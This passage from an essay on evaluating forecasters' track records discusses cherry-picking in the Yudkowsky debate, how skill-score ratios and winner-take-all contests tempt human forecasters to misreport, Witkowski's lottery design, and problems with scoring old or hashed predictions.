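Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected that Jotto999 was applying a standard inconsistently. Jotto999 had said that Yudkowsky's loosely worded successes weren't a track record because they lacked the probabilities and clear resolution found on Metaculus, but then approvingly shared Garfinkel's equally loose evidence of failures. Bensinger found this narrow definition odd, but said that people who adopted it should apply it to good and bad records alike.

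Jotto999 replied that Garfinkel's examples weren't a track record either, and that Bensinger's rule would make it impossible to question almost any pundit. If someone without a scorable record claims to have been good at anticipating events, critics may reasonably point to things they got wrong. But those errors don't justify calling the record bad, because a scorer who counts vague failures must count vague successes too.

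1a3orn's remedy in the Hanson debate was to judge every checkable claim in one document, which keeps both admirers and critics from picking only the claims that suit them. But they can still choose the document, and an essay that defends one thesis contains few independent claims, however many predictions it makes. If a forecaster has written a lot, a scorer could draw passages at random from several years and have someone who doesn't know how events turned out decide which claims are checkable.

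### When scoring changes the forecasts

Forecasters who know the scoring rule in advance may change their forecasts to suit it. The ordinary skill score can encourage this, even though it is based on the Brier score, which is proper.

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance, the consensus says 20%, and her pay depends on her skill score for this one question. The scorer divides her squared error by the consensus's, which is 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. The same squared error therefore lowers her score 16 times as much when the event doesn't happen. She does best by reporting about 2.6%, which gives her an expected skill of +0.54. If she honestly reports 30%, her expected skill is −0.80.

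Subtracting the consensus's error instead of dividing by it solves the problem. Her report can't change the consensus's error, so subtracting it doesn't affect which report is best. With subtraction, she beats the consensus by 0.01 on average if she says 30% and loses to it by about 0.065 on average if she says 2.6%. Bits of credit also reward honesty, because they are a difference between two log scores. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) uses the same principle to design payments based on the difference between each forecaster's score and the average of everyone else's.

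The protection fails if the forecaster can influence the reference, for example because other people copy her. Ratio scores can tempt forecasters to misreport, but the temptation nearly disappears when the scorer pools hundreds of independent questions, because no single outcome changes the denominator much.

Prizes for coming first can reward misreporting even when the scoring rule is proper. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance and another thinks it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever it happens, which raises her chance of winning from 20% to 80%. Her expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to about 0.18, but the prize depends only on who comes first.

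Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about both their scores and beating a rival, and found that they should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%. The winner of a 2017 contest to forecast college basketball games told the organizers that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. The superforecaster who said that part of his 8% for AlphaGo was "playing the game" may have been doing something similar.

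Competition can also push people away from a consensus they agree with. Suppose three forecasters believe that a milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time in a ten-year period, and the closest date wins. If all three name the midpoint, each has a one in three chance of winning. If one of them names a slightly earlier date instead, without any new information, that forecaster's chance rises to nearly one in two, because the earlier date is closest for almost any arrival in the first half of the period.

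Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy if it picks its winner without any randomness. They therefore designed a lottery in which better forecasts earn better odds. Each forecaster's score is 1 minus their squared error, and with n forecasters:

Chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average of the others' scores)

In the example with the 80% and 90% beliefs, the first forecaster now thinks she has a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest and a 49.4% chance if she says 95%, so she no longer gains by exaggerating. But the lottery only slightly favors the better forecaster. Witkowski and colleagues showed that, under some mild conditions, no contest between two people on one event can favor the better forecaster more strongly while still rewarding honesty.

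For longer contests, they proposed running a separate lottery on each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning then approaches 100% as the number of independent questions grows, but this can be very slow. If 80% is the true chance every time, the first forecaster would need about 27,000 questions to have a 95% chance of beating her rival. Comparing Brier scores would take only about 170 questions if both forecasters reported honestly, but the prize would give them a reason not to. The design also assumes that forecasters wouldn't change their beliefs about one question after learning the answer to another, which is rarely true of AI benchmarks.

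### What remains when the forecasts are old

A lottery can't improve forecasts that people have already made, so running one now on essays from 2008 would only add noise. The flaw in ratio scores also matters little here, because nobody wrote those essays to maximize a skill score. Ratios are still unstable on short lists, however.

Forecasters' incentives at the time may have affected what they wrote. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters who expect people to check their work only after an extreme event have a reason to exaggerate its probability, since false alarms don't hurt them and a correct warning makes their reputation. Someone who warned of an imminent AI breakthrough every year was in much the same position. A scorer can't recover what that person privately believed, but can remove the advantage of exaggerating by counting all the warnings.

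Luck, short lists and selective examples are worse problems for old forecasts than for new ones, because the scorer already knows which predictions came true when the search begins. Dated public records help only if they are complete. A hashed prediction proves that someone wrote a forecast before the event, but a person could publish 20 of them and reveal only the one that succeeded. To get credit for one, a forecaster should have to reveal all the others that have come due, and the scorer should count any left unrevealed as misses.
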